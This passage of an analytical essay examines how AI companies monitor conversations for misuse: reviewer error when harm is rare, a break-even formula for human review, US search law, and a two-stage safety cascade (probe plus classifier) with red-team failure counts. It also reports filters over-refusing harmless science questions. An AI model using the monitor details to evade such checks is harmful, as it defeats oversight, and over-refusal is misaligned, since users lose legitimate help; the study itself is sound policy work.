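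These results are suggestive at best for AI companies, because a government can imprison people, whereas a company mostly closes accounts. But people tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopedia, and users can see the monitoring each time a chatbot refuses or changes model. News of police visits after chatbot conversations could also affect people who never meant any threat. None of the three studies separates the effect of wrongful flags from the effect of monitoring itself. If users are bothered that somebody could read their messages at all, they might stay just as cautious even after a company cut its false flags by 90%.

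### Reviewers miss more when harm is rare

False alarms also waste reviewers' time, and they may make reviewers worse at recognising real harm, because a reviewer who rarely finds any may stop expecting it.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% contained one, they missed 16%, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%. The volunteers had got used to answering "no" and did so faster, although the tools were no harder to see when they were rarest.

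People may miss rare targets because they press the "no" key out of habit and notice their mistake a moment too late. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff tested this in 2007 by letting people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tried the same thing in 2009 with simulated X-rays of luggage, which are harder to read, people still missed many rare targets, so hasty key presses don't fully explain the misses in difficult searches.

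In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that making targets rare mainly led people to want more evidence before saying "yes". It did not make them worse at telling a target from a harmless object. A reviewer who becomes stricter in this way makes fewer false accusations, but the strictness becomes a problem when the company relies on its reviewers to catch something dangerous.

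Professionals show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport security officers missed more threats in X-ray images when threats were rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe then tested the effect in a working hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Over nine months, they added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12%. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing that the later session was a study. Still, such a large gap among experts suggests that training alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

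David Gur and colleagues (2003), however, found that rarity had no significant effect on accuracy when 14 observers read chest images in which between 2% and 28% of cases had a given abnormality. Their measure of accuracy captures how well readers separate sick patients from healthy ones, regardless of how suspicious each reader must be before reporting a case. If rarity mainly makes readers require more suspicion before reporting, this measure would not detect the change, so the result is compatible with Wolfe's.

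### Does this apply to reading conversations?

The difficult part of reviewing a flagged conversation is judging what the user meant. The detector often marks the passage that set it off, so the task differs from searching a picture for a hidden object. An experiment with email is somewhat closer to the reviewer's task. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave participants 300 emails to process in a simulated office job, and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages. However, the participants had other work to do, whereas a moderator's whole job is to look for harm.

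Research on judgement has also found that rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide whether written research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones they had previously accepted. A reviewer with this tendency would miss no more harm than before, but would begin to see violations in innocent conversations. The tester in case B might fare worse with a reviewer who had seen only harmless code all week.

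Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) offered a partial explanation in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*. When targets were rare, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call something a target, while people who got no feedback became more willing. This may not carry over to moderators, who often never find out whether a user meant harm and so might be expected to become too suspicious. The study's participants were classifying coloured dots, and the radiologists in the hospital study missed more cancers even though they got no immediate feedback either. To find out which way its reviewers of AI conversations lean, a company would have to test them on cases where it already knows the answer.

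### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can also start giving each alarm less attention, which hospitals call alert fatigue. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn about an allergy or a dangerous combination. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers on such warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Doctors are right to ignore the many warnings that are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't prove they are careless, but they may also dismiss the few warnings that matter.

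Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied what causes the fatigue, using records from 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same appointment. They also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. So if one script in case A produces 200 flags, the reviewer may learn to dismiss encoded text from other users.

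False alarms can also slow responses. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital, where 87% of alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses who had heard more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. The researchers did not assign the alarms at random, so a busy shift might have caused both the alarms and the delays. Unlike moderators, nurses also have patients to look after while an alarm rings, so only the general pattern is likely to apply to moderators.

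Security analysts and police officers who sift platform tips do work closer to misuse monitoring, because they too have to decide whether something suspicious has an innocent explanation. heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA staff as already overwhelmed by the number of reports. From 205,000 tips in 2024, they forwarded about 16,000 cases to state authorities. This 8% ratio does not mean that 92% of the tips were false alarms, because several tips can belong to one case and some relevant tips don't contain enough information to identify anyone.

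### How a looser gate can find fewer harmful cases

If a company lowers its detector's threshold to catch more harmful outputs, its reviewers may miss enough of them to cancel the gain.

The table compares two invented gates applied to the same million outputs, 100 of them harmful. The loose gate is the detector from the earlier example. The reviewers' miss rates at 10% and 1% prevalence come from the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner.

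| | Tight gate | Loose gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 720 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 10% | 0.9% |
| Harmful flags that reviewers miss | 16% | 30% |
| Harmful outputs found | 67 | 63 |

The loose gate flags ten more harmful outputs than the tight gate, but reviewers find four fewer and have to read more than twelve times as many flags. This result depends on how many harmful outputs the tight gate catches. If it caught 75, reviewers would find the same number with either gate. If it caught only 70, they would find 59 of them, fewer than with the loose gate. The result also depends on the miss rates, which come from people looking for tools in pictures. If rarity makes moderators more suspicious instead, reviewers would find more harm with the loose gate but also wrongly confirm more flags against innocent users.

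Limited staff time makes a bigger difference, and it doesn't depend on any psychological effect. If reviewers can read only 2,000 flags, they can read all 800 from the tight gate and find 67 harmful outputs. A random 2,000 of the loose gate's 10,089 flags will include about 18 harmful outputs, and reviewers who miss 30% of them will find about 12. A backlog has much the same result when harm is urgent, because finding a threat a month later may not help.

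Reviewers can avoid most of this loss by reading the highest-scoring outputs first. If both gates use the same detector, the 800 outputs above the tight threshold also have the highest scores under the loose one, so reviewers would reach them first. The extra flags would then reduce detection only slightly, provided that reviewers treat the end of the queue as optional. However, sorting helps less when the scores don't separate harmful outputs from legitimate ones. A working exploit from an authorised tester may score as high as one from a criminal, and then legitimate work fills the top of the queue.

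Companies can also counteract the effect of rarity directly. In the 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets during long periods when targets were rare. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A company could mix known harmful conversations into its reviewers' queue, which would also let it measure how many they miss. But this takes more of the reviewers' time and doesn't reduce the number of innocent users whose conversations they read.

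## When does a flag justify the cost of a closer look?

A flag that is right 0.9% of the time may be worth a reviewer's attention if the output could help someone poison a water supply, but not if it could help someone send spam. The minimum probability of harm that justifies a review depends on how much harm the review could prevent, how much staff time it takes, and how badly it affects a user who turns out to be innocent. A company that puts numbers on these can calculate the break-even probability with simple algebra.

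### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged output is harmful, *L* the loss if nobody stops the harm, and *d* the chance that a review prevents that harm. Let *c* be the cost of the staff time a review takes, and *h* the harm the review does to an innocent user. *L*, *c* and *h* must be in the same unit, such as money.

If the company reviews the flag, it pays *c* whatever it finds. With probability *p* the output is harmful, and the review saves *dL* on average. With probability 1 − *p* the output is harmless, and the review costs the user *h*. The expected gain from reviewing is therefore:

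*pdL* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*h*

Review pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*dL* + *h*) > *c* + *h*, so the condition is:

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*dL* + *h*)

In the example of a million outputs, the detector raises 10,089 flags and 90 are right, a precision of about 0.9%. Suppose a review takes staff time worth 5, does 50 in harm if the user is innocent, and prevents the loss 80% of the time when the flag is right. If the loss at stake is 10,000, the threshold is 55 / 8,050, or about 0.7%, so the flag justifies review. If the loss is only 1,000, the threshold rises to 55 / 850, or about 6.5%, and the same flag doesn't justify review.

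If each loss is 10,000, reviewing every flag prevents losses of 720,000. It also takes about 50,000 of staff time and causes about 500,000 of harm to innocent users, which leaves a net gain of about 170,000. If each loss is 1,000, reviewing every flag prevents only 72,000 for the same staff time and harm, which leaves a net loss of about 478,000.

Innocent users bear ten times as much of the cost as the company, so the answer depends heavily on *h*, which is also the hardest number to measure. At a loss of 10,000, the flag justifies review only if *h* is below about 67. Someone who values a private conversation at 100 instead of 50 would reject the review. *h* should also include small risks of much worse outcomes. If one false flag in a thousand leads to a wrongful ban that costs the user 5,000, that risk adds 5 to *h*.

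A company that counted only its own staff time would set *h* to zero. The threshold would then be 5 / 8,000, or 0.06%, about one-eleventh of its earlier value. This is a reason not to leave the choice of *h* entirely to the company.

The formula also works for other steps. Suppose the company suspends the account as soon as the detector flags it, and a wrongful suspension costs the user 5,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 5,005 / 13,000, or about 39%. A flag that justifies a review can therefore fall far short of justifying a suspension.

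### An average can hide flags that fail

The 0.9% is an average over all 10,089 flags, and the highest-scoring ones are more likely to be right. If the tight gate described earlier uses the same detector, its 800 flags are the ones with the highest scores. The table separates these 800 from the rest, assuming a loss of 10,000 and the same costs as before.

| | Top 800 flags | Other 9,289 flags | All flags |
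|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Precision | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Losses prevented | 640,000 | 80,000 | 720,000 |
| Staff time | 4,000 | 46,445 | 50,445 |
| Harm to innocent users | 36,000 | 463,950 | 499,950 |
| Net gain | 600,000 | −430,395 | 169,605 |

A company that tested only the average would review every flag, since 0.9% is above 0.7%. It would do much better to review only the top 800, because the other flags are right just 0.1% of the time and reviewing them would cancel most of the gain. The company should therefore apply the test to the weakest flags it plans to review.

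### When a review is worth nothing

A review is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better the decision-maker expects to do after learning something than by choosing the best action without it. If a review cannot change any action, *d* is zero and the threshold becomes 55 / 50, or 110%. No probability is that high, so the review is never justified.

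Reviewing a flagged conversation can easily have no effect on what a company does about it. The company may block every working exploit regardless of what its reviewers think, or the reviewers may have no power to restrict an account. Reading flagged conversations can still help the company measure and improve its detector, which changes later decisions, but a modest sample is usually enough for that.

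In case B, a reviewer who opens the conversation cannot tell the security tester from an intruder who claims the same permission, so the review takes away some of the tester's confidentiality without making anyone safer. The review is more useful if the conversation might contain something decisive, such as a target that no client would own. In case A, decoding the base64 can settle the matter.

The formula assumes that the company does nothing if it skips the review. Sometimes the company would restrict the account instead, and a review is then useful because it can spare innocent users. Suppose that restricting an account prevents the whole loss of 10,000 but costs an innocent user 2,000. Without a review, restricting is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%.

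A free and perfect review would be worth most where the company is least sure what to do, which may not be where harm is most likely. At a 0.9% probability of harm, the company would otherwise leave the account alone, so the review gains 0.9% of 10,000, or about 90, by catching harm. At 95%, the company would otherwise restrict the account, so the review gains 5% of 2,000, or 100, by sparing innocent users. At 17%, where the company could reasonably do either, the review gains about 1,670.

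### When there are too few reviewers

A company with enough staff can use the threshold to decide which flags to review. If it has too few, reviewing one flag means leaving another unreviewed, so it should choose the flags where review brings the most benefit per minute.

Suppose the queue contains short chats, which have a 10% chance of harm and take 5 minutes each to review, and long records of an AI system's work, which have a 15% chance and take 30 minutes. Staff time costs 1 per minute, the loss is 10,000, and the other numbers are as before. Reviewing a chat gains 750 on average, or 150 per minute. Reviewing a long record gains about 1,130, or 38 per minute. Both easily pass the threshold, but a reviewer with 40 hours should spend them all on chats, if there are enough, even though the long records are more likely to be harmful.

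A full queue also raises the threshold for review. If reviewing a new flag displaces a chat whose review would gain 750, the company should add 750 to the cost of reviewing the new flag. For another five-minute chat, the threshold is then 805 / 8,050, or 10%. A flag at 5% would fall below that threshold, though it would be worth reading if the queue weren't full.

Having spare reviewers hardly lowers the threshold. If they would otherwise be idle, *c* falls to zero, but the threshold drops only from 0.68% to 0.62% because the user's loss of privacy, *h*, stays the same. A company that reads more conversations whenever its reviewers have time is probably ignoring *h*.

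### Two recent calculations

Published work rarely puts numbers into such a rule. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, works through an imagined customer-service tool that drafts replies and sometimes addresses them to the wrong person. A monitor based on the language model's internal activity sends suspicious drafts to a senior employee. Munigety assumes that 2% of drafts contain the error, that an error costs $50 if it reaches a customer, and that checking a correct draft costs $0.42, or about 30 seconds of the employee's time. Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. At its best setting, the monitor catches 99% of the errors with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero, and the expected cost falls to $8.96.

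In the terms used above, *c* is $0.42, *L* is $50, *d* is 1 and *h* is zero, so a draft is worth checking if it has more than a 0.84% chance of being wrong. The $8.96 excludes the time spent checking drafts that the monitor flags correctly. Including these drafts, about 20 per 1,000, would add roughly $8, still tiny next to $1,000. Leaving out the cost to the customer matters more, because if delaying a correct reply cost the customer $5, the threshold would rise from 0.84% to about 10%.

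Munigety tested the monitor on GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and assumed the costs rather than measuring them. The 99% saving is therefore weak evidence about misuse monitoring, where harm is also much rarer. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would also round to zero, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it would produce about 40 false flags for every true one.

The paper also seems wrong about when to require two monitors to agree before a draft goes to the employee. Munigety recommends this when missed errors are much worse than false alarms, but the paper's own cost formula implies the opposite. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but lets more errors through, so it makes sense when false alarms are the worse mistake.

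Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured the benefit and the damage of acting on a flag. Four small models solved maths problems step by step. After some steps, Theron inserted a tag that gave the model's confidence as either 10% or 95%, and compared the results. The low tag made the models more likely to recover and reach the right answer after a wrong step, but it often made them abandon sound reasoning after a correct one.

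If an outside detector decides where to insert the low tag, its break-even precision is the damage on correct steps divided by the sum of that damage and the gain on wrong steps. This is the threshold formula with *c* set to zero, *h* replaced by the damage, and *dL* replaced by the gain.

Instructing Microsoft's Phi-4 to re-examine its work when confidence was low produced a gain of 35 percentage points and damage of about 9, so the detector would break even if 20.5% of its flags were correct. The same instruction gave Mistral-7B a gain of only 2.5 points and damage of 11, so 81.4% of the flags would have to be correct. The break-even figure for Phi-4 is uncertain because the measured damage was not statistically significant.

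A tag on a maths problem is very different from an employee reading a conversation, so these percentages don't apply to human review, but the reason for Mistral's high threshold does. Doubt seldom helped Mistral fix its mistakes, so even a correct flag brought little benefit. Likewise, if a company's reviewers seldom prevent harm, it needs a more precise detector before review is worth the damage to innocent users.

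### The objection that privacy is a right

In all of these calculations, a large enough benefit can outweigh a user's loss of privacy. Many people reject this because they believe a person has a right not to have strangers read their private conversations without good grounds for suspecting that person, and that a benefit to other people is not such a ground. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they defeat ordinary appeals to the general welfare.

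The formula produces results that are awkward to explain to a user. If the tester in case B asked why someone read the conversation, part of the answer would be that exploit code is sometimes dangerous, which at least concerns the tester's request. But the answer could also be that the company had a quiet week or recently raised its estimate of the losses that criminals cause.

The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In the example, 9,999 innocent users lose some privacy so that others are safer, and nobody asks or compensates them. Some, like the tester, will lose it repeatedly, while most users lose none.

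Someone who takes this view could require a fixed level of suspicion before each kind of step. For example, a company might promise that no employee will read a conversation unless the chance of harm is at least 5%, and that it will not report anyone to the police unless the chance is much higher. The 0.9% flag would then be too weak to justify reading the conversation, whether the loss at stake was 1,000 or 10,000.

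### What US courts require before a search

US courts have worked out rules of this kind for the police. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The police generally need a warrant to search private papers, and a judge grants one only for probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime.

Some smaller intrusions need less evidence. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and peering into its window about a dozen times. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, stopped them and patted them down for weapons. The Supreme Court allowed this even though he lacked probable cause. It required what lawyers now call reasonable suspicion, which has to rest on specific facts that the officer can state, not just a hunch.

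The Court has never defined reasonable suspicion as a percentage, though it has said that the standard requires considerably less than proof that wrongdoing is more likely than not. Even so, a 0.9% chance would be hard to defend as reasonable suspicion. A flag does point to something specific, such as exploit code, but that isn't enough, because an officer who stopped everyone carrying a screwdriver could also point to something specific.

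Police can sometimes use a detector without any suspicion. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one officer wrote a driver a warning for speeding while another walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. The Supreme Court held that the sniff did not infringe any legitimate privacy interest, because it could reveal only illegal drugs and nobody has a right to hide those. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Court added that police may not prolong a completed traffic stop to wait for a dog without reasonable suspicion.

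The reasoning in *Caballes* depends on the detector responding only to what is unlawful. A non-specific flag, such as one for exploit code or base64, does not meet that condition. Drug-sniffing dogs may not meet it either. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the infallible dog is a legal fiction, and cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time in artificial tests.

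*Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned how the police must prove that a drug-detection dog is reliable. A dog had alerted twice to the same man's truck. The first search found ingredients for making methamphetamine, which the dog was not trained to detect, and the second found nothing. Florida's highest court required records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a fixed requirement. It held that a certificate or recent training in controlled conditions can be enough if the defendant can challenge that evidence.

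Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, argued that field records can mislead. If officers find nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier, and nobody records the drugs it missed. That's a fair point, but a controlled test of a dog has the same weakness as a test of an AI detector. It doesn't show what share of the dog's alerts on the road are correct, because drugs may be much rarer there than in the test.

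### May the police look after software finds a match?

The closest legal parallel to a flagged conversation is a file that software has matched to known child abuse material. Google's staff look at such material once, and the company stores a hash value, a short string of characters computed from the file. An identical file produces the same string, so software can recognise a copy without anyone opening it. Google then reports the match, sometimes with no further human check.

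Courts disagree about whether the police may open a flagged file without a warrant. Berzon explained in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court opinion from California, that a private party's search can make a later police search lawful only if the police go no further than the private party did. Google's software had matched four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails, but nobody at the company had opened them. An officer opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court held that this was a new search because the officer learned details the match had not revealed. It also found that the government had not proved the images were exact copies of ones Google's staff had seen, and it vacated the conviction.

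In a similar case, *United States v. Maher*, a New York appeals court also held that the police needed a warrant, but added that a match may well provide the probable cause a judge needs to issue one (Raggi, 2024). So a good enough detector can justify human viewing, but a judge should decide that before the police look. The court upheld the conviction because the police had reasonably believed that they did not need a warrant.

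Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, reached the same conclusion about warrants for an appeals court in Virginia. The court noted that no evidence showed how accurate Google's matching was, or whether it ever matched two different files. It still declined to exclude the evidence, because too much had happened between the unlawful viewing and the later discoveries. The police had first obtained a warrant for the home of a couple with two children. They seized ten devices there and found nothing, because the suspect, an older son, had moved out. A flag can therefore harm innocent people other than the account holder, even when the police have a warrant.

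An appeals court covering Florida took the other side in July 2026. According to Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, an officer who opens a matched file learns nothing materially new, because an employee has already viewed an identical one. The court relied on evidence that different files almost never share a hash value, including an estimate that the chance is less than one in a billion. By Newsom's count, appeals courts are now split three to three on whether such a match can replace an employee's viewing of the file itself.

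That estimate applies only to exact matches. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in Wilson's case, points out that perceptual hashing can also match files that are not identical. This makes it more like the detectors AI companies use. In *United States v. Johnson*, Pan (2026) considered a Google tool that flags a video if any part of it resembles known material. She knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a substitute for human viewing. Her court left the question open and upheld the conviction on other grounds.

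The judges on both sides would probably find a 0.9% flag on a conversation much easier to decide. Newsom relied on the near certainty that the officer would see only what an employee had already seen. Someone who opens a flagged conversation lacks that certainty and will usually find lawful material that no one has read before.

### These rules bind governments and not companies

None of these cases limits what OpenAI or Anthropic may read, because the Fourth Amendment applies only to the government and to private parties acting on its behalf. As Berzon notes, a private party may carry out a search that would be unconstitutional if the government did it. Contracts and privacy laws can restrict a company, but it doesn't need a warrant or reasonable suspicion to have an employee read a flagged conversation.

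A company's right to look does not automatically give the police the same right. Under its terms, Google "may" review users' content, but Raggi held that this did not remove users' expectation of privacy against the government.

A company's review can still affect whether the police later need a warrant. Once an employee has lawfully opened a file, the police can generally look at the same file without one. If only software has examined it, the police need a warrant under the rulings in *Wilson*, *Maher* and *Lowers*. Having staff check each case before reporting it will reduce mistaken reports to the police, but it may also remove a judge's check on the cases that are reported. That loss should also be counted in *h*, at least for conversations that might end in a report.

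### How those who weigh costs can reply

People who prefer to weigh harms against benefits can accept much of the objection. If the formula seems to give privacy too little weight, they can say that *h* is too low and should include any chilling effect on other users and the extra burden on those who set off the detector repeatedly.

Judges weigh costs when they decide how much suspicion to require. In *Terry*, the Supreme Court compared the need for the search with the intrusion on the person. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), it allowed police to stop every car at a drunk-driving checkpoint without suspecting any particular driver. The police stopped 126 vehicles and arrested two drivers, a rate of 1.6%. The Court stressed how brief the stops were, about 25 seconds on average. So even a legal system built on rights may permit an intrusion that is rarely justified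 in the individual case, if it is small.

A traffic checkpoint is a poor model for reading conversations, though. It delays drivers by half a minute, reveals very little about them, and treats them all the same. Someone reviewing conversations may learn about a person's illness or marriage, and a detector for exploit code singles out people in certain jobs.

A better reply is that weighing costs can support a fixed minimum. The company chooses the numbers, and it may choose badly because it bears *c* but not *h* and may overestimate *L* after a scandal. A rule such as "no employee reads a conversation below 5%" will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it may still do less damage than letting the company justify a lower threshold whenever it likes. Users and auditors can also check a fixed rule more easily.

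With this reply, the two sides nearly agree about ordinary cases, but they still disagree about why the rule matters. Someone who judges the rule by its consequences would drop the minimum if good evidence showed it did more harm than good, while someone who sees privacy as a right would keep it, at least until the harm became very large.

### Very rare, very large harms

The formula gives extreme results when the possible loss is huge. If the loss in the example were 10 million instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 145,000. About 1 in 99,000 unflagged outputs is harmful, which is above that threshold. Under the formula, the company should then read all million conversations, whether or not the detector flagged them.

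A catastrophe would be rarer than that, so the answer depends on a guess about the rate. Suppose that one conversation in 100 million helps someone cause a loss of 10 billion, and that the other numbers stay the same. Reading a random conversation then prevents an expected loss of 80 and costs about 55, so the company should read everything. If the true rate is one in 200 million, the expected benefit is only 40, so the company should not read everything. To show that the rate is that low, a company would need about 600 million clean results, by the rule of three described earlier. Nobody is likely to have that many, so whoever guesses the rate effectively decides whether everyone's conversations stay private.

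Universal reading would also change the other numbers. Reviewers who see one real case in 100 million conversations would probably miss it, which lowers *d*. Halving *d* is enough to reverse the result at that rate. If people knew that staff read everything, many would stop confiding in the system, which raises *h* for everyone. These corrections weaken the case for universal reading but don't rule it out, because a larger imagined loss can always outweigh them.

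A fixed minimum avoids this but has trouble with a different case. Suppose a detector for the design of dangerous pathogens flags a conversation, the flag has a 1% chance of being right, and the possible loss is again 10 billion. Under a 5% minimum, no employee may read the conversation, although the expected loss is 100 million. It is hard to believe that anyone's right to privacy requires the company to leave it unread.

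In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man carrying a gun did not justify a search, but it left open whether a tip about a bomb would have to be as reliable. Similarly, many philosophers who believe in rights accept that a right gives way when enough lives are at stake. They then have to say how many are enough, which involves some of the same guesswork as weighing costs.

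Even so, reading flagged conversations about pathogens is much easier to defend than reading everything. At a precision of 1%, employees read 99 innocent conversations for each real case, compared with about 100 million if they read everything. The lower minimum for catastrophic harms should apply only to conversations that a detector has flagged, and only if the company has evidence of how often that detector is right. Otherwise the company could set aside the ordinary limit for any conversation just by naming a terrible outcome.

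## How much can automated checks settle before a person reads anything?

Even if a possible loss is large enough to justify reading flagged conversations, most of the people whose conversations staff read will have done nothing wrong. A company can reduce their number by running a second automated check on every flag and sending staff only what still looks suspicious. Engineers call this a cascade, in which the first check screens everything using little computing power and the second uses more but examines only the flags.

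### What a second check does to the odds

In the example of one million outputs, the detector raises 10,089 flags, of which 90 are correct. Suppose the company runs a larger AI model on each flagged exchange, and this second check keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful and 100 harmless outputs remain flagged, so precision rises from 0.9% to 46%. The second check has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises the odds that a flagged output is harmful from 1:111 to 95:111.

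The 1% figure is doubtful because the 9,999 harmless outputs had already looked bad to one detector. They are not a random sample of harmless outputs. Suppose about a fifth of them contain exploit code or encoded text requested for a lawful reason, and the second check responds to the same features. It would then flag about 20% of them instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio would drop below 5, and precision would reach only 4%.

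| | Detector only | Second check with unrelated errors | Second check with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs still flagged | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| Harmless outputs still flagged | 9,999 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 46% | 4% |
| Hours of review at 5 minutes each | 840 | 15 | 174 |

Even the worse of the two second checks keeps employees from reading the conversations of about 8,000 innocent users, and it wrongly clears only four or five harmful outputs. But whether anyone should read the remaining flagged conversations can depend on whether the first and second checks make the same errors. With the costs assumed earlier and a potential loss of 1,000, review is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 6.5%. A flag with a 46% chance of harm is well above that threshold, while one with a 4% chance is below it.

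With a loss of 10,000, the 46% flag would pass the 39% threshold for suspending an account without reading anything. But the company should still have someone read first. With the same numbers, reading gains more than three times as much per flag as immediate suspension, because over half of the suspended users would be innocent.

A company can measure how far its checks share errors by running the second check on two samples, one of detector flags that people have confirmed as harmless and one of ordinary harmless outputs. If the second check flags 1% of the ordinary outputs but 20% of the detector's false flags, the two checks are reacting to the same things.

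The remedy is a second check that uses different evidence. In case A, software can decode the base64 and run the detector on the plain text, which settles the matter without anyone reading the message. A second automated check doesn't work in case B, because the tester's contract is outside the conversation.

A cascade also can't recover what its first stage misses. The detector in the example misses ten harmful outputs, so the second check never runs on them. Designers therefore usually set the first threshold low and accept many false flags at that stage.

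### Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, which takes almost no extra computation. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive pieces of text so that one odd word would not be enough to flag a conversation.

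If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refuses to continue if the final score is too high. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper for general readers, compares the second stage to a manager. It is acceptable for the probe to flag too much because a flag leads only to another automated check.

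The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries, so about 99% of escalations would have ended without a refusal.

This cascade decides whether Claude may answer, not whether an employee reads the conversation, but a company could put the same two stages in front of its reviewers. If the company sent them everything the probe flagged, they would have over 100 times as much to read than if it used both stages.

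### What the refusal rate leaves open

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Since nearly all queries are harmless, the false-positive rate still can't be much higher than 0.05%.

The refusal rate alone is a poor guide to precision, which also depends on the share of queries that are harmful. If a system refuses 500 of a million queries and catches all 100 harmful ones, the other 400 refusals are false and precision is 20%. If only 10 of the million are harmful, the same 500 refusals give a precision of at most 2%.

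Anthropic's summary also reports that refusals fell 87% from the 0.38% rate of the system it published in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report a smaller drop. A system of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, compared with 0.036% for a cascade without the probe and 0.050% for the final version with it. The probe didn't reduce refusals, but it cut the computation the cascade needed to about an eighth. The final version also held up best when people tried to break it, with one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

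The paper offers some evidence on whether the probe and the classifier make the same errors. On attempts to get around the safeguards, their scores agreed less closely than two classifiers' scores did, which helps explain why the combination caught attacks that either one alone would have missed. But precision depends on whether both stages flag the same harmless exchanges, and a test on attacks can't show that. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, and its score gets more than half the weight in the final result. A biologist whose harmless request the probe has flagged is therefore more likely to be flagged at the second stage too.

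A low refusal rate in one product also doesn't carry over to the next. Fable 5's classifiers extend this earlier work with extra coverage, according to an Anthropic statement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic also gave them the wide safety margin described earlier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the filters moved the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. A second check can't protect users if a company decides to block anything near a whole field of science.

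### Why the check should read the request too

Anthropic's older design used one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's answer. The newer design scores the answer together with the request, because some answers can't be interpreted alone. In case A, the encoded answer looks suspicious by itself, but with the request it is plainly what the user asked for.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both designs against people who were paid to defeat them. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the joint one had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. Two failures are too few for a precise comparison, but it makes sense that the joint classifier did better.

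Refusals, which matter more to innocent users, fell from 0.073% of real traffic with separate classifiers to 0.038% with the joint one. This suggests that seeing the request helps the classifier clear some harmless answers as well as catch harmful ones. Part of the fall could have other causes, because the joint classifier used a larger model to check answers and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. The joint classifier also cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it.

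The request helps only when it contains the missing fact, so a joint classifier still can't clear the tester in case B.

### Who gets a second check

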